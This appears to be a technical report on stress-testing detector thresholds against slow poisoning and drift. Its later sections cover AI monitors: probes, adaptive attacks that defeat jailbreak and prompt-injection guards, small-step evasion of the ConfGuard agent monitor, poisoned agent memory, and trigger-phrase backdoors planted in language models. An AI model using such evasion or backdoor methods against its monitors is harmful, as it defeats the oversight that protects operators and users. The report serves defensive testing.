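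1. Formalise the learner and the attacker. Write down the update rule, the sources of the data, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can change.
2. State the attacker's limits, such as the largest share of traffic the attacker can supply or the highest false alarm rate the operator will tolerate.
3. Find the best attack within those limits, by proof or by numerical search.
4. Bound what the attacker gains from it, for example as a displacement, a number of planted points or a probability of success.

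For a centroid detector, all four steps can be worked out mathematically. Few other detectors have a formula for the best attack, so in steps 3 and 4 the team has to run many attacks on recorded data and keep the worst result. That result is only a lower bound on the attacker's possible gain, because an untried attack might do better, whereas a proof gives an upper bound. Kloft and Laskov argue for this reason that experiments can't establish security, which concerns what could happen rather than what happens on average. A stress test can show that a detector is weak, but it can't show that the detector would withstand attacks the team didn't try.

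### Listing what can move the baseline

A table of every input to the update loop makes the first step easier. The one below is for a fictional company whose detector scores file downloads and refits its threshold every week.

| Input | Who can change it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Download events | Any employee, or anyone with a stolen password | Shifts the mean and the spread |
| Analysts' "harmless" labels | Analysts, or anyone who misleads them | Returns flagged events to the baseline |
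| List of exempt programs | IT administrators | Removes events from scoring |
| Timestamps | Whoever controls the machine that sends the log | Moves events into or out of the current window |
| Trusted data and saved thresholds | The detector's administrators | Changes the standard that the limits refer to |

For each row, the team writes down the most that one person or account could contribute. These maximums are the limits for step 2. The team also has to define the attacker's share the same way throughout. In the industrial tests by Ozbek and colleagues, for example, a 10 per cent budget meant planted records equal to 10 per cent of the clean pool, or 9.1 per cent of the combined data.

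### Replaying recorded data in time order

The test itself runs on a recording that covers many refits. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show drift, however one splits it. The replay works like this:

1. Fit the detector on the earliest part of the recording and set its threshold as an operator would on the first day.
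2. Feed in the later events in their original order, and let each refit use only events that have already arrived.
3. Save every baseline and threshold along the way.

Shuffling events before splitting them into training and test sets can make a detector look far better than it is. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) tested two Android malware classifiers on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. With shuffled data, where the training and test sets both covered all five years, the F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.84. When the classifiers were trained on 2014 and tested on the following four years in order, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and shuffling usually puts at least one member of each family into the training data.

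Shuffling doesn't explain the whole gap, because the classifiers in the time-ordered test also had less training data and were never retrained. A fairer comparison changes only the split. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) includes such a control. It runs a random split of the same files through an identical pipeline.

Kan and colleagues give three rules for a fair test. Training data must come before test data. Harmless and malicious examples must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to tell old software from new. And the proportion of malware must be realistic. In their time-ordered test, one classifier's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.80 when the proportion of malware in both the training and test data was raised from 10 to 90 per cent.

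Information from the future can leak into a test even when the data is split in time order. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial control systems, lists other leaks: windows of readings that straddle the boundary between training and test data, scaling factors calculated from the whole recording, and thresholds tuned on the test data. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds that running averages need a delay, so that an event can't influence the average the detector compares it with.

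Testing from several starting dates shows how much the result depends on the date chosen. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) split its power-grid data at eight dates and tested each time on the data that came later. The F1 score averaged 0.88, with a spread of 0.06, and mostly declined for later dates. A single split, with three quarters of the data used for training, gave 0.80. The model that made most use of the order of events scored highest on shuffled data, at 0.99, but its score also fell the most, by 0.12, in the time-ordered test.

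Replaying the data through a very simple detector also helps. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) retested detectors that learn from graphs of the programs, files and connections on a computer in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. They set each threshold at the highest score among harmless validation data, without using the test period. A plain list of the program names and paths seen in training matched or beat the chosen neural detectors on key measures across four datasets. If such a list does as well as the detector under test, the data probably can't show whether the detector has learned anything more useful.

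### Injecting changes over a grid

The team then adds artificial changes to the recording and repeats the replay. Each run combines one value from each of five settings:

- **Rate:** how much the injected data change from one refit to the next.
- **Duration:** how many refits the change lasts.
- **Attacker's share:** from well below the expected limit to somewhat above it.
- **Direction:** towards a known harmful example, away from it, or sideways. One direction should change only how features vary together, because, as Hinder and colleagues note, tests that check features one at a time miss this.
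- **Shape:** a steady ramp, a sudden step, an oscillation, or a ramp that starts during real drift.

Five rates, three durations, five shares, four directions and four shapes make 1,200 combinations. The team can start with a few widely spaced values and add more where the result switches from pass to fail. Hong similarly spaced the 16 drift rates more closely around the expected boundary. Each combination also needs repeated runs with different random choices. Even if a detector catches nothing in 80 runs, the number Hong used, its true detection rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

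A comparison between shapes of change is fair only if the changes are the same size. Sharing a parameter, as in Hong's experiment, doesn't ensure this. The team should give each shape the same peak displacement and also record its typical (root-mean-square) size, since shapes with the same peak can differ in typical size. For example, a sine wave with a peak of 0.5 has a root-mean-square size of 0.35, while a ramp from 0 to 0.5 has a root-mean-square size of 0.29.

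For change detectors that compare two windows, the team can calculate the worst shape instead of guessing it. Hinder and colleagues' method goes as follows:

1. Write each comparison between two windows as a row of weights, positive for events in one window and negative for events in the other, so that multiplying the row by a sequence gives the difference between the two averages.
2. Solve for a sequence that changes over time but gives zero for every row.
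3. Rescale the sequence to lie between 0 and 1, and use it as the probability of drawing each event from one data source instead of another.

On average, the resulting stream looks the same in every pair of windows, so the detector has no consistent difference to find. The team can then check whether such a stream also moves the threshold. If it does, the team needs a second change detector with different windows.

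### An attacker who adapts

A fixed grid represents an attacker who never learns from failure. The evidence that this is too easy a test is consistent, though it comes mostly from other kinds of defence. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested guards meant to stop people from talking a language model into breaking its rules. Guards that reduced a fixed attack's success almost to zero failed in about one episode in three once the attack adapted to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. The defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones. The 40 cases behind that figure were selected because they were vulnerable, so it is evidence of a weakness but not an estimate of the typical failure rate.

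Work on privacy shows the same pattern. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studied whether an attacker can work out which texts were used to build a language model's vocabulary. Removing the most revealing entries cut the attacker's AUC to 0.548, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. An attacker who knew about the removal and measured something else raised the AUC to 0.694. The closest case to threshold poisoning is the study by Koh and colleagues described earlier, in which filters stopped every older attack but failed against new ones designed to evade them.

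To simulate such an attacker, the team gives a colleague or an optimisation program a copy of the detector, all its checks and the limits from step 2. The attacker tries an attack on the copy, sees which check stopped it, changes the plan and tries again. The team then runs the best plan once on a part of the recording that the attacker hasn't seen. It should repeat the search whenever it changes the detector, because the old plan was tuned to the old checks. The team can also test a second attacker with partial knowledge, but it should base its verdict on the first, because real attackers can often fit a model nearly the same as the detector's.

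### Controls and measures

Two replays contain no attack. One leaves the recording untouched and shows how much the threshold moves by chance. The other covers a real episode of harmless drift, such as the month when the company introduced a new backup program. Without this second control, a detector that raised an alarm at every change would pass the test.

At every refit, in every run, the team records the following:

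- the catch rate on a fixed set of known-bad cases, which the current model scores afresh each time
- the displacement of the threshold from its last checked value
- the false alarm rate on recent data that people have checked
- the time from the start of the change to the first alarm that would make someone investigate
- the harm done before that alarm, counted as harmful events that the original detector would have caught and the current one missed

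The known-bad cases should include some that score only slightly above the threshold. If they all scored 10, the catch rate would stay at 100 per cent even as the threshold rose from 3 to 9. The team also has to decide what counts as a catch. Guerra and colleagues found that several systems flagged some part of an attack but identified too few of the programs involved to support an investigation. That may be enough to raise an alarm, but it is much less useful for limiting the damage.

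### A worked test

The fictional company's detector scores 100,000 downloads a week, of which 70 are harmful. The scores are distributed as in the earlier worked example. The threshold is the mean plus three standard deviations of the week's accepted scores, and it starts at 3. If a refit would raise the threshold by more than 0.2, the software keeps the old one and alerts an analyst. A cap on each account's contribution limits an attacker to 5 per cent of the accepted events.

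Before the first run, the team sets the pass mark, which is that over 12 weeks the miss rate must stay below 30 per cent and the episode of harmless drift must not set off an alarm. The attacker plants every event just below the current threshold. In the ramps, the attacker's share grows by half a percentage point a week. The figures are expected values, without random variation.

| Run | First alarm | Highest threshold | Highest miss rate | First alarm, revised check | Highest miss rate before it |
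|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched replay | None | 3.00 | 16% | None | 16% |
| Harmless scores rise by 0.3 over 12 weeks | None | 3.30 | 24% | None | 24% |
| 5% share from the first week | Week 1 | 3.00 | 16% | Week 1 | 16% |
| 1% share in alternate weeks | None | 3.15 | 20% | None | 20% |
| Ramp to a 2% share | None | 3.35 | 26% | None | 26% |
| Ramp to 2% during the harmless rise | None | 3.65 | 36% | Week 4 | 25% |
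| Ramp to a 5% share | None | 4.20 | 58% | Week 5 | 25% |

The detector fails because its check stops only the hasty attacker, whose first batch would have raised the threshold by 0.67. The patient attacker reaches the same final share without ever raising the threshold by more than 0.16 in a week. By the end of the 12 weeks, the detector has missed about 145 harmful downloads that the original threshold would have caught.

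The run during the harmless rise is probably the most useful, because the team might easily have left it out. The threshold passes when tested against the drift alone or the 2 per cent ramp alone, but the two together bring the miss rate to 36 per cent.

To fix this, the team starts comparing each new threshold with the checked value of 3. Harmless drift in the controls raises the threshold to 3.3, and the miss rate reaches 30 per cent at 3.48, so the team sets an alarm for anything above 3.4. As the last two columns show, the patient attacker now sets off an alarm in week 5, after about 15 additional misses instead of 145.

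The team then has to run the adaptive attacker again. Knowing the new limit, this attacker levels off at a share of 2.2 per cent, which holds the threshold just under 3.4 and sets off no alarm. The miss rate settles at 27 per cent, which is within the pass mark but adds about eight misses a week for as long as the attack continues.

Counting false alarms on recent harmless data exposes this attacker. They fall from 135 a week to about 34, whereas in the drift control they stay at 135. An alert that fires when they drop below half their usual number would catch the attack. The team would have to count them on checked data, because an attacker could hide a fall in the total by setting off about 100 junk alarms a week.

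With this alert, the detector passes if the cap on accounts holds and somebody reviews the threshold when harmless drift reaches the limit. At the speed in the control, the drift would take about 16 weeks to reach it.

A single summary figure would have hidden some of this. Kan and colleagues propose "area under time", which averages a performance measure over successive periods. *DRMD* (2025), a later malware detector, also uses it. In the patient attacker's run against the original check, the catch rate has an area under time of 0.65, although by the end the detector catches only 42 per cent of harmful downloads. The average is useful for comparing two classifiers that age gradually, but for a threshold under attack, the team should look at the whole curve.

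### Planted test cases in the live system

A replay can't show that the live detector has the same settings as the tested copy, or that it still works six months later. For that, the team sends planted test cases, known-bad examples that do no real damage, through the live detector:

1. Prepare cases from several kinds of harmful behaviour, including some that only just exceed the original threshold.
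2. Send them by the same route as real events, at irregular times.
3. Keep the list of planted cases somewhere the detector and its training software can't read.
4. Match the alarms against the list, and count the misses.
5. Remove every planted case from the data before the next refit.

The last step matters most for cases the detector misses, because they would otherwise enter the baseline and the team would poison its own detector.

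Planted cases also have to look like real attacks in every respect except the damage. If they all come from an account called "test", the detector may flag them because the account is unusual, and keep flagging them after poisoning has stopped it from detecting real attacks. If an administrator has exempted that account, the detector will miss them all.

Published experiments show how easily a detector can catch test attacks by their incidental details. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, a list of familiar names was enough to catch many attacks. Kloft and Laskov guarded against this problem by giving their exploits the common attributes of harmless web requests, so that only the harmful content set them apart. A team can check its own test cases by sending harmless versions from the same account, at similar times and with the same file names. If the detector flags these as well, it is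 probably reacting to the details they share with the attacks.

A library of planted cases tests a detector only on anomalies similar to those cases. An attacker who adds records around one target can hide that target from a nearest-neighbour detector and leave the scores of most other cases unchanged. The team should therefore add new cases regularly and report their results separately from those of the existing cases, so that a change in the mix of cases isn't mistaken for a change in the detector.

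### How many cases

If the detector catches all n planted cases, the miss rate could still be above zero. The largest rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. With 300 cases and no misses, the miss rate is at most about 1 per cent. With 30 cases it could be almost 10 per cent.

This calculation treats the cases as independent. Kloft and Laskov's 69 examples came from 20 exploits. If a detector caught all 69, but variants of the same exploit always succeeded or failed together, the test would provide only 20 independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

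To notice a decline, the team needs enough cases to tell the old catch rate from the new one. Suppose the detector normally catches 95 per cent, and the team wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall to 90 per cent, with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false signal. The usual approximation gives

n = ((1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10))/0.05)² ≈ 150.

Misses come in whole numbers, so the exact figures differ slightly. With 150 cases and a signal at 13 misses, the team would notice the fall 75 per cent of the time. With 180 cases and a signal at 15 misses, it would notice 81 per cent of the time. Detecting smaller declines takes many more cases, about 820 for a fall from 95 to 93 per cent.

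### Checking the results as they arrive

These sample sizes are for a single test. A team that ran a new test every week, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false signal, would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false signal in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a method that allows a team to look at the results after every case. Applied to planted cases, it has four steps:

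1. From an initial set of cases, calculate an upper limit on the original miss rate.
2. Choose how large an increase is tolerable.
3. After each new case, calculate a lower limit on the current miss rate, using a formula that remains valid however often the team looks.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerable increase.

The method keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a level the team chooses. It also ignores changes in the data that don't affect performance, unlike change detectors that compare raw inputs. It requires the correct answers, which are often unavailable for live events, but the team always has them for planted cases.

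When the miss rate can drift, the guarantee applies to its average since monitoring began, and that average responds slowly to late changes. If the detector misses 5 per cent of the first 1,000 cases and 10 per cent after that, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 7.5 per cent. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them does, which turns the method into a change detector. The guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms.

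A simpler version is possible because each planted case has only two outcomes. It is a form of the CUSUM test:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. For each miss, add ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693.
3. For each catch, subtract ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054, but never let the total go below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 5.

About 13 catches cancel out one miss. While the detector catches 95 per cent of cases, a false alarm occurs about once in 10,000 cases. If the catch rate falls to 90 per cent, the alarm comes after about 200 cases on average; at 85 per cent, it comes after fewer than 100. This agrees with *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which shows that the expected delay of a related method shrinks in proportion as the harm grows. At 100 planted cases a day, the team would learn of a fall to 90 per cent in about two days and have a false alarm about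 every three months.

The alarm means only that the detector now misses more of the planted cases, which may be due to poisoning, harmless drift that raised the threshold, or a software fault. The team can roll back to the last checked version and run the same cases through it. If the catch rate recovers, something changed in the baseline, the model or the threshold since that version, and the team can use the saved refits to find out when. If it doesn't recover, the cause is elsewhere, for example a log that no longer reaches the detector.

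## Thresholds on monitors of AI systems

Companies that run language models use monitors to catch agents that take harmful actions and users who ask for help with attacks. Most of these monitors learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless behaviour, so they are classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. But each one produces a score, an operator usually sets a threshold on that score, and the threshold can fail in the ways described so far.

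The score can come from any of these sources:

- a classifier that reads the text going into the model or coming out of it
- a probe, which is a small model that reads the watched model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text)
- a second language model that reads the conversation and gives a verdict or a suspicion score
- statistics of an agent's actions, such as how many files it opens compared with its usual number

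Probes need little extra compute because they use activations that the monitored model already computes. They can also be used to monitor the model itself for bad behaviour. *Telling FIBS* trains probes to detect sabotage and lies, and notes that direct comparisons of probes with monitors that lack access to activations have given mixed results.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error on a validation set that contained only short prompts. Because attacks are rare, they gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate.

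### Longer prompts

The tests included harmless and harmful prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers built these prompts by surrounding short requests with large amounts of computer code. The table shows how some of the monitors performed.

| Monitor | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
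|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Attention probe, switched to highest token scores | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
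| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first two probes missed nearly all the long attacks while their false alarm rates fell. Whether a probe misses more attacks or raises more false alarms on long prompts depends on how it combines its token scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and all other tokens score 0. The average score is 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 0.0006 in one of 900,000, so a probe that averages scores and has a threshold of 0.3 catches only the shorter prompt. A probe that uses the highest score raises more false alarms as prompts get longer. If harmless tokens have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 4.5 flags 0.3 per cent of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 95 per cent of those with 900,000.

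Training on long prompts fixed most of this but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe that averaged over a short moving window worked nearly as well without training on long prompts, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests.

They also combined probes with a language model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide. However, an attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model.

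### New traffic, new models and user feedback

A change in what users ask can move the false alarm rate even if the monitor stays the same. The selected probe flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts but 6.7 per cent of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks. If such questions grew from 1 to 5 per cent of traffic on a service with a million prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 7,600 to 10,000 a day. With a percentile threshold, the monitor would miss more attacks instead.

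The miss rate also depends on the methods attackers use. The same probe missed 9 per cent of short attacks, 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several conversation turns, and 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

A new version of the watched model is a particular problem for probes, because a probe multiplies activations by fixed weights and the new version may represent the same request with different activations. If this lowers the scores of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, the monitor misses more attacks and the false alarm rate doesn't change. Classifiers that read text avoid this problem, but their scores can also change if the new version writes longer or differently worded answers.

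Retraining the probe doesn't restore the old scale. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the one with the best validation result instead of a middling one lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points, so the starting point alone affects the probe's performance. The operator therefore has to choose a new threshold after every retraining and check it with planted test cases.

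User feedback can bring harmful examples into the training data with the wrong label. Suppose a monitor flags 900 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. Users appeal the flags on 90 of the harmless prompts, and attackers appeal all 100 of theirs. If the operator labels all 190 appealed prompts "harmless" and retrains on them, more than half of those labels are wrong. Deliberate poisoning can do more damage with less data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that poisoning 1 per cent of a jailbreak classifier's training data produced an 87 per cent miss rate on general harmful queries.

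There is little evidence from live monitors. Kramár and colleagues' work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but the error rates above come from test sets, some of them synthetic, and don't show how the deployed probes' scores have changed since release. The points above about new model versions and user appeals are inferred from how monitors work, not from measurements of a live service.

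### ConfGuard and the history it relies on

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives unusually direct evidence of slow poisoning against a monitor for an AI agent. The agent schedules maintenance for machines such as jet engines. A neural network uses sensor readings to predict how many cycles of operation an engine has left, capped at 125. A language model then reads the prediction and the relevant manual and orders immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action.

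An attacker can plant false instructions in the manual or slightly alter the sensor readings, and ConfGuard has a separate check for each. The check for false instructions compares the agent's decision with the one a fixed rule derives from the prediction. It stopped all 300 attempts to change the urgency of the maintenance through the manual, as its design guarantees, but it did not stop attempts to change other details such as part numbers.

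That check does not help against false sensor readings, because the rule uses the same corrupted prediction. Used on its own, the check raised the sensor attack's success rate from 54 to 88 per cent, because it overrode the language model when the model cautiously chose an inspection.

The other check, which the researchers call a physics clock, deals with the sensors. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle. The check works as follows:

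1. Take the last 30 accepted predictions for the engine and subtract from each the cycles that have passed since. (Predictions near the cap may stay there.)
2. Use the median of these as the expected value.
3. Measure how far the new prediction lies above or below it, and how far the prediction's margin of error extends below zero.
4. If any of these exceeds its threshold, send the case to a person and leave the prediction out of the history. Otherwise, accept it and add it to the history.

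If the engine had 100 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 90 now. The published figures imply a threshold of about 20 cycles, so a prediction of 60 goes to a person because it is off by 30, while a prediction of 75 passes because it is off by only 15.

#### Setting the false alarm rate

Leaving rejected predictions out of the history protects it but causes runs of false alarms. If the prediction has really changed, the monitor keeps comparing new values with an outdated history. With a history of five predictions, a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of clean readings flagged 14 per cent.

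Arunkumar and colleagues corrected this by running the whole monitor over complete engine histories and raising the threshold until the average rate was acceptable, which reduced it to 3.4 per cent. This method guarantees the expected rate only if future engines resemble those used for calibration, and a 5 per cent target requires at least 19 calibration engines.

#### Small steps

An attacker who knows the thresholds can keep every step inside the accepted range. Each accepted prediction enters the history and lowers the expected value, so the next prediction can be lower still. The researchers calculate that an attacker needs at least four readings (3.4, rounded up) to trigger a needless maintenance order for an engine at the cap. A median of 30 values should slow the attack, because it moves little until the attacker has supplied about half of them.

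The table shows how often attacks on 100 simulated engines produced needless maintenance orders, as a share of readings from healthy engines. The first attacker targets a single reading, and the history before it is clean. The others keep attacking from the moment the engine starts to degrade.

| Attacker | Fixed range of allowed values | Physics clock, 30 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the threshold, alters one reading | 53% | 4.6% |
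| Applies one fixed disturbance throughout | 100% | 14% |
| Does as much damage as possible and ignores the monitor | 100% | 14% |
| Takes small accepted steps and replans each time | 100% | 64% |

The clock raised an alarm before any harm on every engine in the second and third attacks, but on no engine in the last attack. Shorter histories were easier to shift, and the attacker's success rate was 85 per cent with ten predictions and 87 per cent with five. A stricter threshold helped little. With five predictions, lowering the threshold from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles reduced the attacker's success rate from 87 to 78 per cent and raised the share of clean readings sent to a person from 3 to 17 per cent.

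These figures are an upper bound on what an attacker could do, because the simulated attacker could produce any prediction within reach of the allowed sensor changes, and a real one might not manage that. The published rule for ordering maintenance also doesn't match the results. It requires the whole margin of error, 28 cycles either side of the prediction, to lie below 25 cycles, which would need a negative prediction that the monitor would reject. The results fit a rule of ordering maintenance when the lower end of the margin falls below 25.

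Leaving a failing engine in service is the more expensive error, which the researchers price at $50,000, compared with $200 for needless maintenance. The persistent attacker caused this error on 22 per cent of readings from failing engines, with or without a monitor. The neural network limited the attacker, who could typically raise its predictions by only 9 cycles but lower them by 67. A different network's predictions might be easier to raise.

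#### The proposed repair

Arunkumar and colleagues propose comparing predictions with the last state that a person verified, a form of fixed reference. They tested a version that updates the expected value only at inspections. Inspections every 25 cycles reduced the persistent attacker's success rate to 48 per cent, from 64 per cent with the rolling history. Inspections every 50 cycles raised it slightly, to 66 per cent, because the old reference no longer matched the engine. They call this a partial repair and say that a full one needs a reference the attacker can't change. They also suggest treating a long run of falling predictions as a warning in itself, but report no results for this.

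An attacker can also flood the monitor by deliberately triggering it. Doing so sent 96 per cent of cases to a person and effectively stopped the agent, though this attack is easy to notice.

### Poisoned agent memory

Some agents store past tasks and their solutions, and look up similar ones when a new request arrives. An attacker who plants a false record can influence later decisions. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose DREAM, a defence that gradually reduces the weight of suspicious records. DREAM represents each record as a vector (a list of numbers), adds random noise, and measures how stable the vector is and how it compares with the average of the whole memory.

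DREAM flags a record if its stability score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean of all records. If the scale is reversed so that high scores are suspicious, this is the familiar threshold of the mean plus k standard deviations, with k = 0.8. The figures in the table are not results from the study. They were calculated by applying this threshold to the score distributions from the earlier worked example, with poisoned records in place of harmful events.

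| Poisoned share of memory | Threshold | Poisoned records missed | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | – | 21% |
| 10% | 1.65 | 0.9% | 5% |
| 30% | 2.87 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3.79 | 42% | Almost none |
| 70% | 4.47 | 68% | Almost none |

The low multiplier makes the threshold much harder to disable than one with k = 3, but it flags a fifth of the records in a clean memory. DREAM can tolerate these false positives because it lowers weights gradually and can restore them. When many records are poisoned, though, the threshold rises and the defence misses a growing share of them. Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious.

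In a test on hospital records with the model GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 2 per cent and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 71 to 85 per cent. It also had the lowest attack success rate of the defences compared when the attacker planted between 4 and 64 records. However, the threshold depends on the share of records that are poisoned, which can't be calculated from the number planted without the size of the memory.

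The results also varied erratically with DREAM's setting for how fast weights decay. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time at a setting of 0.6, about 99 per cent at 0.7 and 0.8, and less than 1 per cent at 0.9, so an operator could easily choose a bad value.

The score has a weakness that an informed attacker might exploit. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, a vector's stability depends only on its length and on chance. An attacker who planted records with vectors of ordinary length would remove stability from the signal, leaving only the comparison with the memory's average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method could try to make poisoned records look stable, but argue that this would take a much stronger attacker than those in current studies.

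A robust threshold wouldn't be enough either. One of the rival defences flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability, using a threshold based on the median and the MAD. In the same hospital test, the attack still succeeded against it every time.

### How few documents can poison a language model

The attacker's share of the data matters most for thresholds based on averages, but the number of poisoned documents can matter more for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

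The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught a model to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

They didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic later stages, and newer work suggests that many weaken:

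- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that with 0.01 per cent of the data poisoned or less, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts after the final stage. Each result comes from a single run.
- In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which planted a preference rather than a trigger, about 40 per cent of the effect survived fine-tuning in the smallest model but under 15 per cent in the larger ones.
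- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning 2 per cent of the examples of refusals. It worked over 90 per cent of the time, but later training on clean preference data deactivated it.

Poisoning can also take more than 250 examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tried to pass on a general tendency to misbehave, using about 30,000 fine-tuning examples. Using 250 poisoned examples had no effect, and using 750 to 3,000 had a weak effect that didn't appear in every run.

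None of this shows that 250 documents can move a monitor's threshold. If an attacker plants 250 events among a million, a threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations rises from 3 to only about 3.004. The results matter more for a monitor that is a fine-tuned language model, since a small number of examples might give it a backdoor. Capping the attacker's share would then be a weak defence, and adding clean data might not dilute the poison. Planted test cases would probably miss the backdoor too, unless they happened to contain the trigger. But Souly and colleagues tested models that write text, so the number of examples needed to backdoor a monitor is still unknown.

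### What official texts require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops and data poisoning, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developer must remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data.

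These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers.

Many of the detectors in this report may fall outside Article 15, which covers only high-risk systems. A misuse filter on a general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. Under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, though a system that monitors water pressure might.

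In the United States, NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations monitor an AI system and its components in production, and plan for user feedback, appeals, incident response, recovery and changes to the system. The framework doesn't specify how far a threshold may move or how often to test it, so operators have to decide both.
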